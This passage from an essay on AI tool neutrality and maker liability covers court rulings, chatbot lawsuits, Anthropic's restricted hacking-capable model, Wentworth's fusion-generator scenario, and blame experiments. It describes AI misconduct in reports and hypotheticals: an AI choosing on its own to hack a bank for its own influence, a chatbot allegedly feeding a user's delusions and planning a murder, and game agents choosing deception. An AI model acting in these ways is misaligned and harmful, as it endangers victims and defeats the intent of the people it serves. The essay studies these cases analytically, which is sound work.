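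The ruling protected a maker who only designed and sold a product with lawful uses, but it did not protect Grokster and StreamCast, whose software let users exchange files directly. In 2005 the Court accepted that the software had lawful uses but found other evidence that the companies wanted people to copy music and films illegally. They had pursued former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service known for illegal copying. They had not tried to develop filters, and they earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court noted that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

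*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a much worse harm. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on a Turkish nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. The companies did not meet that standard by treating the group's supporters like their billion other users and failing to stop them.

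Two years later the Court applied the same test to gun companies in a unanimous opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, which appears in FindLaw's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. Petitioners v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels. It alleged that the companies supplied dealers they knew were breaking the law, declined to control how dealers sold their guns, and designed guns to appeal to cartel members. One pistol, for instance, bore a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

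The Court had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, and Mexico had not shown that they knew which dealers were breaking the law. The Court treated their failure to police the dealers as an omission, and noted that the pistols might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. It concluded that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies took part in the illegal sales and wanted them to happen.

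Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943 of helping a doctor to distribute morphine illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, which is at least 300 times as much by weight. It also gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the authorities had warned it that criminal doctors were using it as a supplier. The pharmacy had encouraged him to buy more, which goes beyond selling morphine to a doctor who might misuse it.

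The most recent ruling made this kind of liability even harder to establish, at least in copyright law. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about illegal file-sharing in 2013 and 2014. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeated infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. The Court held that Cox had neither induced the infringement nor provided a service tailored to it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

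Under the majority's rule, a provider is liable only if it did one of those two things. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the limit. She thought that ordinary aiding and abetting should remain a third basis for liability, and that a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that a harm is substantially certain to follow. In her view, Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice might identify a household's connection without showing who had used it.

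Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with buyers of its recorders and could not know which of them would break the law. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can learn what a particular customer is doing and decide whether to keep serving them. The objection is even more relevant to chatbots, because a company that runs one can often see what a user is asking for, not just that the user is online.

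Uplift plays a small role in these rulings. Suppliers of guns, video recorders or internet connections can escape liability even when what they supplied was indispensable to an offence. Just Security finds a similar pattern in two federal prosecutions. Managers of Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, went to prison after employees edited the advertisements to help customers avoid detection. Prosecutors accused the delivery company FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, but it had given them the same service as other customers, and the prosecutors dropped the case during the trial.

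Just Security identifies three differences between the companies: how detailed their help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far they had built their business around the crimes. The first is closest to uplift, because detailed help for a particular crime is likely to be more useful to the criminal than general help. It can also show that the helper wanted the crime to succeed.

None of these Supreme Court cases settles whether a company can be liable for negligence, which does not require a wish to help the criminal. Mexico's suit was mainly about negligence, but Mexico needed to prove aiding and abetting because a 2005 statute bars most suits against gun companies over other people's crimes. That statute, which Congress passed to stop a series of such suits, does not cover AI companies.

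### Suits over what chatbots told violent users

Courts now face these questions about chatbots. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reports that by early September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers, including 30 new ones about a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two weeks later the company filed dozens of motions asking an American court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*.

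The Florida State University shooting has led to further suits since the widow's in May. In August a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In one of the Florida cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also relied on the constitutional protection of free speech, which the widow says cannot shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

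The Supreme Court's cases mostly favour OpenAI on the claim that it aided the shooting. ChatGPT has a great many lawful uses, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI wanted anyone to use it for murder. Like the platforms in *Taamneh*, OpenAI offered the gunman the same service as everyone else. A failure to alert the police also looks like the kind of omission that seldom counts as aiding a crime.

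The comparison with *Taamneh* is also weaker because the Court stressed that the social-media companies had not encouraged, solicited or advised the Islamic State. A chatbot that tells someone when a campus is busiest does give advice, in the ordinary sense of the word, and adapts it to that person. OpenAI can reply that no employee chose the answer or knew why the gunman wanted it. That is a strong reply to an accusation of intent, but a negligence claim would depend on whether the company should have expected such requests and trained the chatbot to handle them differently.

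Another suit claims more than uplift. It concerns a North Carolina woman who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan her husband's murder. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit says that the chatbot fuelled her delusions that he was abusive, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. If that is true, the chatbot influenced her reasons as well as her abilities. Her choice would be less informed than the kind Hart and Honoré had in mind, and harder for OpenAI to use as a defence. But her delusions would not necessarily make her an innocent agent, since she could still have known that murder was wrong.

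American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Such suits would depend less on what a company intended and more on whether it could have built a safer system. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose how the systems work and what their limits are. It relies on the professional's judgement as a safeguard, so it is less relevant when the user is the source of the danger.

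California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can still argue that the user was to blame.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A maker can also act on foreseeable misuse before anyone sues. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers could use such a tool.

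Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's worry about attackers was therefore well supported. The benefit to defenders was less certain, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

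The seven-month figure also suggests that Anthropic's restriction could delay attackers but not stop them permanently, since other developers would have reached a similar level around November if they kept to the earlier trend. A delay is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. Under Hand's formula, the restriction becomes harder to justify once attackers can get the same help from a competitor.

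After briefly withholding this class of model from the public, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company that runs its own model can take such precautions, so "the user chose to do it" excuses it less than it would a hammer maker. Anthropic's own warnings would also make it hard for the company to argue later that it could not have foreseen the misuse of such a model for hacking.

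### Why blaming the maker need not excuse the user

Some defenders of the blame version may worry that holding makers responsible lets criminals off lightly. That would be the pie fallacy again, and *Causation in the Law* illustrates the mistake with an example. If one man pays another to commit a murder, the killer contributes just as much to the death as if the idea had been his own. The employer may have hired him to avoid making that contribution with his own hands.

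Similarly, the usual rule for damages in common-law countries makes each person who substantially contributed to causing an injury liable for all of it. If a court awards a victim $10 million against a killer and a negligent company, the victim can collect the whole sum from either, though not twice. This matters because the killer often has no money. Some American states instead divide damages by percentage of fault, so assigning a larger share to the company can reduce what the killer owes, but it does not reduce the killer's guilt for the murder.

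A user who acts under coercion is less culpable, and the same may be true of one whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion, but uplift gives the user no such excuse. A person who asks a program to design a weapon, receives a good design and carries out an attack has made the same choice as someone who spent ten years learning to design the weapon alone.

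## Whether power, autonomy or purpose makes a tool less neutral

According to the last step of the uplift argument, the neutrality claim weakens as optimization power grows. But a tool might also become less neutral because it makes decisions its user once made, or because its maker built it to do harm. A weapon that picked its own targets would have all three properties, so nobody could tell from it which one mattered. Tools with only one of these properties are more informative.

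### A fusion generator and a question nobody asked

The AI researcher John Wentworth described a tool made dangerous by its power alone in a 2020 blog post, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to the language models of the time, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The user powers a house with it and posts the plans online, and soon the whole world has cheap, clean electricity. But the user never asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but the request didn't require it to say so. Eventually other people work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

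GPT-N has almost no autonomy in this story, since it only answers a question. Nobody built it to make weapons, and the user means well. The danger comes from GPT-N's ability to find a design that no human had found. A human engineer could cause the same disaster by inventing the same generator, but she would understand her own design and would have had years to notice the problem.

The story does not refute the preference version of the neutrality claim. That version allows for bad effects when users are vicious or ignorant, and in the story the bomb-makers are vicious and the original user is ignorant. Morrow's clause on ignorance applies even to people who could not have known what to ask.

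Still, ignorance explains less here than it does in an ordinary accident. A cook who throws water on burning oil lacks knowledge that other people have. Wentworth thinks that people in general won't know the right questions to ask about a design they can't fully understand. If so, the user was no more ignorant than most people, and was just as ignorant before GPT-N existed. That ignorance became dangerous only when a tool could produce designs like this one.

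Suppose one new design in 1,000 has a hidden danger, and users notice 99% of the dangers in designs simple enough for them to understand but only 10% in more complicated ones. Users would then miss 10 dangers in a million simple designs and 900 in a million complicated ones. The users and the care they take are the same in both cases, so the hazard version of the claim is false for a tool that moves users from simple designs to complicated ones.

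The story is also a problem for the blame version of the claim. The bomb-makers are to blame for their bombs, but it is hard to blame the original user much for not asking a question that hardly anyone would have thought of. If anyone else is at fault for the plans becoming public, it is more likely the people who built GPT-N, who could have made it give a warning.

### Table saws, levers and dice

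Wentworth compares GPT-N to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a saw, because it's obvious how a saw can hurt someone. But people will most want a powerful AI's help with problems that are too complicated for them, and they are least likely to see the dangers in those problems. Wentworth compares this to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw. Some saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and Wentworth argues that the designers of AI systems need to provide similar protection that doesn't rely on every user's care.

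His reason is that relying on the designer for safety is like rolling dice once, while relying on users is like rolling them every time anyone uses the system. Suppose each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that the user fails to foresee. After 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and after 100,000 it is above 99.99%. A designer with a 5% chance of getting a built-in safeguard wrong would run a much smaller risk, provided the safeguard covers every use.

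Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was not impressed at first. He wrote in the comments that nothing is inherently safe, including a knife, which nobody would give to a baby. In his view, the usual argument for building AI as a mere tool was that it would remove one kind of risk, because a tool would not be optimizing against its users. The argument did not claim that tools are harmless. He thought that anyone who wants others to worry about a further risk should show that its probability multiplied by its harm is reasonably high.

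Wentworth replied with a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. Blaming the pilots would have missed the flaw in the design. A third commenter pointed out that the mistake was common because the levers were close together as well as alike, and that nobody knows how close an AI's disastrous uses are to its useful ones. Wentworth agreed that the comparison was imperfect and suggested a cockpit with many switches and dials, where some rare, undiscovered combination of settings retracts the landing gear.

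Shah accepted the dice analogy but thought Wentworth's conclusion was too strong. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, because people learn how accidents happen and take more care. Programmers already use software to catch their own mistakes, and AI could help in the same way. If the chance of a disaster stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total chance never exceeds 10%, however long people use the technology.

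Shah's reply works for accidents that people can survive and learn from. If a generator overheats, engineers can improve the next one. But nobody can recall a bomb design once it is public, and the first half of Wentworth's post is largely about this. Both could be right if most mistakes people make with AI designs are like the overheating generator and a few are like publishing the bomb design. How many are like the bomb design depends on which designs remain to be found, and Bostrom leaves that same question open for easy weapons of mass destruction.

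### Who gets the design

Another commenter read the scenario as a story about "democratization of very dangerous technology" rather than about an AI that fails to do what people want. The remedies would then be to keep the most powerful models private, limit what released models can do, and make them harder to retrain for weapons research.

On this reading, the scenario is an example of the uplift argument, except that the people who build the bombs never use GPT-N. They work from the published plans, so GPT-N gives them uplift through a user who did not intend it. Limiting who could use GPT-N would help only if none of the remaining users made the same oversight. Wentworth says that limiting access isn't enough, since a small, carefully chosen group could also ask for the generator out of a wish to help the world and forget to ask about bombs.

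A more sceptical commenter objected that a bomb-maker would need materials and secrecy as well as a design, and that charging the equipment for a fusion reaction would take enough electricity to attract the authorities' attention. The third step of the uplift argument has to allow for such obstacles. Wentworth assumes them away, so the scenario illustrates what would follow if such a design existed but is no evidence that one does.

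GPT-N's training could make the problem worse, because a language model learns from what people have written. One commenter imagined that 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet, and only the careless 1% would publish. A model trained to continue published articles would then imitate the careless inventors.

More power could also have prevented the disaster. GPT-N was already able to recognize that the generator could become a bomb. If it had checked every design for such dangers before returning it, the user's failure to ask would not have mattered. A program with more bits of optimization power can therefore be safer than one with fewer, if it uses some of that power to look for dangers. This is a problem for any version of the sixth step that says danger must increase with power.

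Wentworth concludes that the harder the problems an AI can solve, the more it needs its own model of what people want. A commenter suggested a system that would keep talking to its user until it was clear that the user understood and approved of the consequences for society. But a system that withholds a design because of its own estimate of what people want makes a decision that used to be the user's. So these remedies for the dangers of power would give the tool more autonomy.

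### When the AI chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how autonomy affects people's judgements. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks into hundreds of accounts at a bank. In one version, a malicious user tells the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank. In the last, he mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to get money to increase its own influence.

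The participants then rated, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The table gives the averages.

| Who chose what | Brown as a cause | AI as a cause | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
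| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The ratings reversed when the AI, instead of Brown, chose to hack the bank. Letting the AI choose the goal as well gave it much more autonomy but made no significant difference to the ratings. People therefore seem to have responded to who chose the crime rather than to each further increase in autonomy.

Brown's intentions changed along with the AI's autonomy, which makes the result harder to interpret. He wanted a crime only in the first version, so people may have rated him lower in the others because he was more innocent. Some participants mentioned intentions and foresight in their explanations, which supports this. In a follow-up experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to rob the bank, people rated Brown at 84 as a cause and the AI at 56. When it told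 him only to make money, and the robbery was his idea, they rated him at 93 and the AI at 27.

An AI that gave the order to rob the bank got 56, while Brown got 82 for giving the same order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to disobey. If so, an AI that follows an order seems to pass on the intention of the person who gave it, while a person who follows an AI's order seems to have chosen to follow it.

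The experiments varied the AI's autonomy but not its capability, so they don't test the sixth step of the uplift argument. In every version of the original story, the AI does the hacking itself. The version with the malicious order is a case of nearly complete uplift. Brown supplies an idea and a sentence of instructions, and the AI supplies all the skill, yet people rated Brown as the greater cause. This fits the view that a powerful tool does not reduce its user's responsibility. To find out whether a tool's power affects people's judgments, researchers could keep the malicious order the same and vary how much of the hacking the AI could do.

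### Adding the company that built it

Another experiment gave the AI's developer a part in the story. In one version, Brown orders the robbery, and the developer has released the AI even though its own tests showed that the AI could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the AI chooses the robbery, and the developer has failed to do adequate tests that could have revealed the problem. These are the average ratings for causing the losses:

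| Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the robbery, and the developer ignored its tests | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The AI chooses the robbery, and the developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

In the version where the AI chose the robbery, adding the negligent developer lowered Brown's rating as a cause from 51 to 38, and his blame from 50 to 36. The story also said that Brown had left the AI running while he went to buy groceries, which might have been expected to raise his ratings. People rated the malicious Brown about the same with or without the developer. The AI's ratings did not change significantly in either version.

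People blamed the developer heavily without blaming the user who wanted the crime any less. At least in public opinion, then, blaming a maker does not seem to excuse the criminal. People reduced the blame only for the user who had asked for something innocent. The evidence for that drop is fairly weak because it comes from comparing separate groups of participants and only just reached statistical significance.

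The innocent user's rating also depended on how the story described the AI. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that plans and a second component that carries out the plan. Brown's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 in the version where the AI chose the robbery, though he had done nothing different. When Brown was malicious, his rating stayed near the top of the scale. A lawyer defending a careless user might therefore benefit from describing the technology in detail. Such ratings are a poor guide to how much the user contributed, but they could still affect a verdict, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an injury.

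The preference version is also hard to apply to the story in which the AI chooses everything. Brown has no vicious wish and asked for nothing. A defender could say he didn't know what the AI would do, but that would count a person who chatted about politics as the ignorant user of a bank-robbing tool. The preference version was meant for tools that people use to get something they want, and it becomes less informative as a system's actions depend less on anyone's request.

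### Agents that rank their options morally

Autonomy has a different effect on the value version, the claim that artifacts cannot embody moral values. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that people usually stand between an ordinary machine-learning system and its effects, as when a doctor ignores a bad recommendation. An artificial agent pursues its goal without that supervision, so any moral judgement has to come from its design.

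Swoboda and Lauwaert think an agent embodies a value if it contains a model that ranks its options by that value and that ranking reliably affects its choices. Behaving as a moral person would is not enough. A cash machine that shows the correct balance acts in line with honesty, but it has no representation of honesty and only follows an instruction to display a number.

They support this with results from 134 text-based adventure games, in which researchers had labelled actions that involved wrongs such as killing, stealing and deception. One agent had learned only to score achievements. Another had an "artificial conscience", a language model that estimated how immoral each possible action was and made the agent less likely to choose the worse ones. The second agent behaved better than the first in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 also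 behaved better in nearly all of them when instructed to be a good and moral person.

The results show that designers can change an agent's moral behaviour, and that its design is a reason to expect such behaviour. They are less decisive against Pitt, who could say that the values belong to the people who wrote the instructions. Swoboda and Lauwaert answer that the agent has goals and makes decisions to reach them, which is most of what Pitt requires for having a value. They do not claim that it is conscious or has desires, so part of the disagreement is about whether something needs a mind to endorse a state of affairs.

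If they are right, power and neutrality are less closely linked than the sixth step suggests. The artificial conscience did not make the agent better at finding ways to score points, and sometimes made it pass up a profitable crime. It made the agent less neutral in the value version's sense, and probably less dangerous too.

### The European ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps have a harmful purpose but little power. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and the app returns a realistic image of that person naked. Skilled photo editors could make such images long before AI, and the apps can't plan an attack or design a weapon. The European Union has nevertheless banned them since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever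 is higher, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, defended the ban by pointing to what the apps are for. In the Parliament's press release *AI Act*, he said that they harm real people, mostly women, "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them". On this view, the app itself is objectionable. This fits Miller's account of embodied values, because features that exist only to undress people without their consent have no other reasonable justification.

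The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from selling or launching a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. The ban also covers a system with an innocent purpose if its design or capabilities make these images a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical changes, and if it lacks reasonable safeguards against them. These safeguards include training the system to refuse requests for such images, filtering its output and giving people a way to report abuse.

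The rule for users does depend on purpose. Someone breaks the law by using a system for the purpose of making the images, but not by producing one accidentally or by doing lawful work with a system that lacks adequate safeguards. The ban also lets companies develop the underlying technical ability. The same program may lawfully produce the same kind of image if the person in it has explicitly consented.

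A maker of a general image program can therefore break the law without wanting anyone to use it to make fake nudes of strangers. That part of the ban is closer to the uplift argument than to McNamara's reason, because it depends on what the program makes easy and what obstacles a user faces. The regulation's statement that the apps "enable abuse at scale" is about hazard.

A harmful purpose does little by itself to make an app dangerous. Imagine two nudification apps with the same code, price and advertising. One owner wants to humiliate women, and the other has copied a popular product without thinking about the victims. The apps would do the same damage, although the first owner is probably more to blame. In practice, a harmful purpose usually does increase the danger, because a company with one will advertise the harmful use and leave out safeguards. The advertising may make more people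 willing to try it, and without safeguards more of them can succeed.

So a tool can be far from neutral without being powerful. But nobody in the fusion scenario had a harmful purpose, so purpose can't explain that case. The sixth step requires only that power can make a tool less neutral, and it would still hold if purpose and autonomy did so too.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a different part of the uplift argument, the assumption that an AI model is safe or unsafe in itself. A model here means the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They think this assumption underlies several expensive efforts, including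 companies' searches for dangerous behaviour before release and policymakers' attempts to find how much training computation makes a model risky enough to regulate.

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that checks whether a server has a certain security flaw. The server's owner could use it to protect the server, and an attacker could use it to break in. Both could make the same request and get the same answer, so inspecting the model would not reveal which use was coming.

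An essay on a personal blog, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, makes a similar point with a system that can only detect whether a picture contains a hot dog. Engineers made the system safe by restricting its output to two answers, however capable the model inside it might be elsewhere. The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it doesn't count against the uplift argument, since this system gives a bomb-maker no uplift. Uplift depends on the tool people can actually use, including its restrictions.

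The comparison with a computer is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone who might plan a crime already has a computer, so an ordinary laptop adds almost nothing to what they can do. A model that could design what only a few experts can design now would add a great deal. It may be impossible to prevent all misuse of either one, but the uplift argument requires only that some models add more danger than others.

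A tool's danger depends on the combination of the tool, its users and the setting, which can seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The table gives hypothetical numbers of successful attacks per year with two programs in three settings.

| Setting | Weaker program | Stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use it, and defences are poor | 2 | 20 |
| Only approved customers can use it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
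| Defenders use it for six months before anyone else | 1 | 0.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could work out the danger from the program alone. The stronger program causes 20 attacks in one setting and 0.3 in another, and it is safer with approved customers than the weaker program is on open release. But in the first two rows of the table, replacing the weaker program with the stronger one makes the same setting several times as dangerous. This counts against the hazard version of the neutrality claim, under which such an increase can't happen.

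Toxicity is a property of substances, even though its effects depend on the dose and the person. Someone can die from a large enough dose of salt and survive a small enough dose of cyanide, and the lethal dose depends on body weight. Toxicologists therefore specify a dose and a species, after which cyanide is clearly more toxic than salt. Similarly, a claim about a model's uplift can be precise if it specifies the users, the task and the baseline.

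The last row of the table is a problem for the uplift argument, because the stronger program leads to fewer attacks there. Defenders used it to repair more weaknesses before attackers got it. If such settings are common, the sixth step can't be a general law that more power makes a tool less neutral. It holds in settings where the extra power helps attackers more than defenders. But even the last row contradicts the hazard version, because changing the tool changed the danger.

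Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* in May 2024. He agreed with many of their points but argued that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model, while at other times it is better to change the product around it or the place where people use it. He thought blanket statements against either approach were unhelpful. His question of where to intervene is easier to answer than the question of where safety is located, because people can compare the effects and drawbacks of particular measures.

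Narayanan and Kapoor later developed a broader position. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being separate, superintelligent beings. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a broad range of defences in which alignment, meaning work to make AI systems behave as people intend, is "only one part". They want society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central. Their position leaves room for work on models and fits with the uplift argument, since greater resilience reduces the harm that a given amount of uplift can do.

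### Regulating uses

People who hold that safety isn't in the model often favor regulating uses and leaving the technology alone. This is attractive because a program that finds a poison may also find a medicine, and restricting the program might delay both, while a rule against poisoning people doesn't affect the medicine. Governments also have long experience with laws against murder, theft and fraud, which apply whatever tool the criminal used.

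Danger depends on the tool, the user and the setting together, but that is not a reason to prefer this policy. In the earlier formula for successful attacks, halving any one factor halves the result. A law that deters users lowers the share who are willing to attack, a safeguard in the tool lowers the share who are able to, and better locks lower the share who get through. Which measure is best depends on how much each one costs and how far it lowers its factor.

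The measures also overlap. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 attacks a year, a safeguard would stop half of them, and a new criminal penalty would deter a tenth of the attackers. Alone, the safeguard would prevent 50 attacks and the penalty would prevent 10. Together they would prevent 55, because the safeguard would have stopped half of the attacks that the penalty deters. Each measure therefore prevents fewer additional attacks when the other is already in place.

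Rules on use work best when the authorities can find the users, the users fear punishment, and a court can compensate the victims. Someone who commits tax fraud with a chatbot may meet all these conditions. An attacker who expects to die doesn't fear punishment, and no fine could compensate for a destroyed city.

The EU's legislators faced a milder form of the problem with nudification. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement from a campaign group that supported the ban, noted that existing law mainly covered the spread of such images on platforms, which happens after someone has already made them. A few popular apps may also have a million users between them, and the apps are then much easier to inspect than the users. The EU's ban covers both the companies that supply the tools and the people who use them to make the images.

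Rules on tools also have limits. If anyone can download a model and run it privately, the maker can no longer add a filter or refuse a customer. Under the EU's law, the corrections that count as reasonable therefore depend partly on how the system was released. A small or anonymous developer in another country may also ignore the law. In such cases, better defences and laws against harmful use may be the only protections left.

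In the fusion scenario, a rule against making bombs would apply only to people who already had the plans. The person who asked for the generator and published the design would have broken no rule on use, unless a government already required a safety review of new energy designs before publication. That review would work only if someone recognized the danger in time, and GPT-N might be better at this than any human reviewer.
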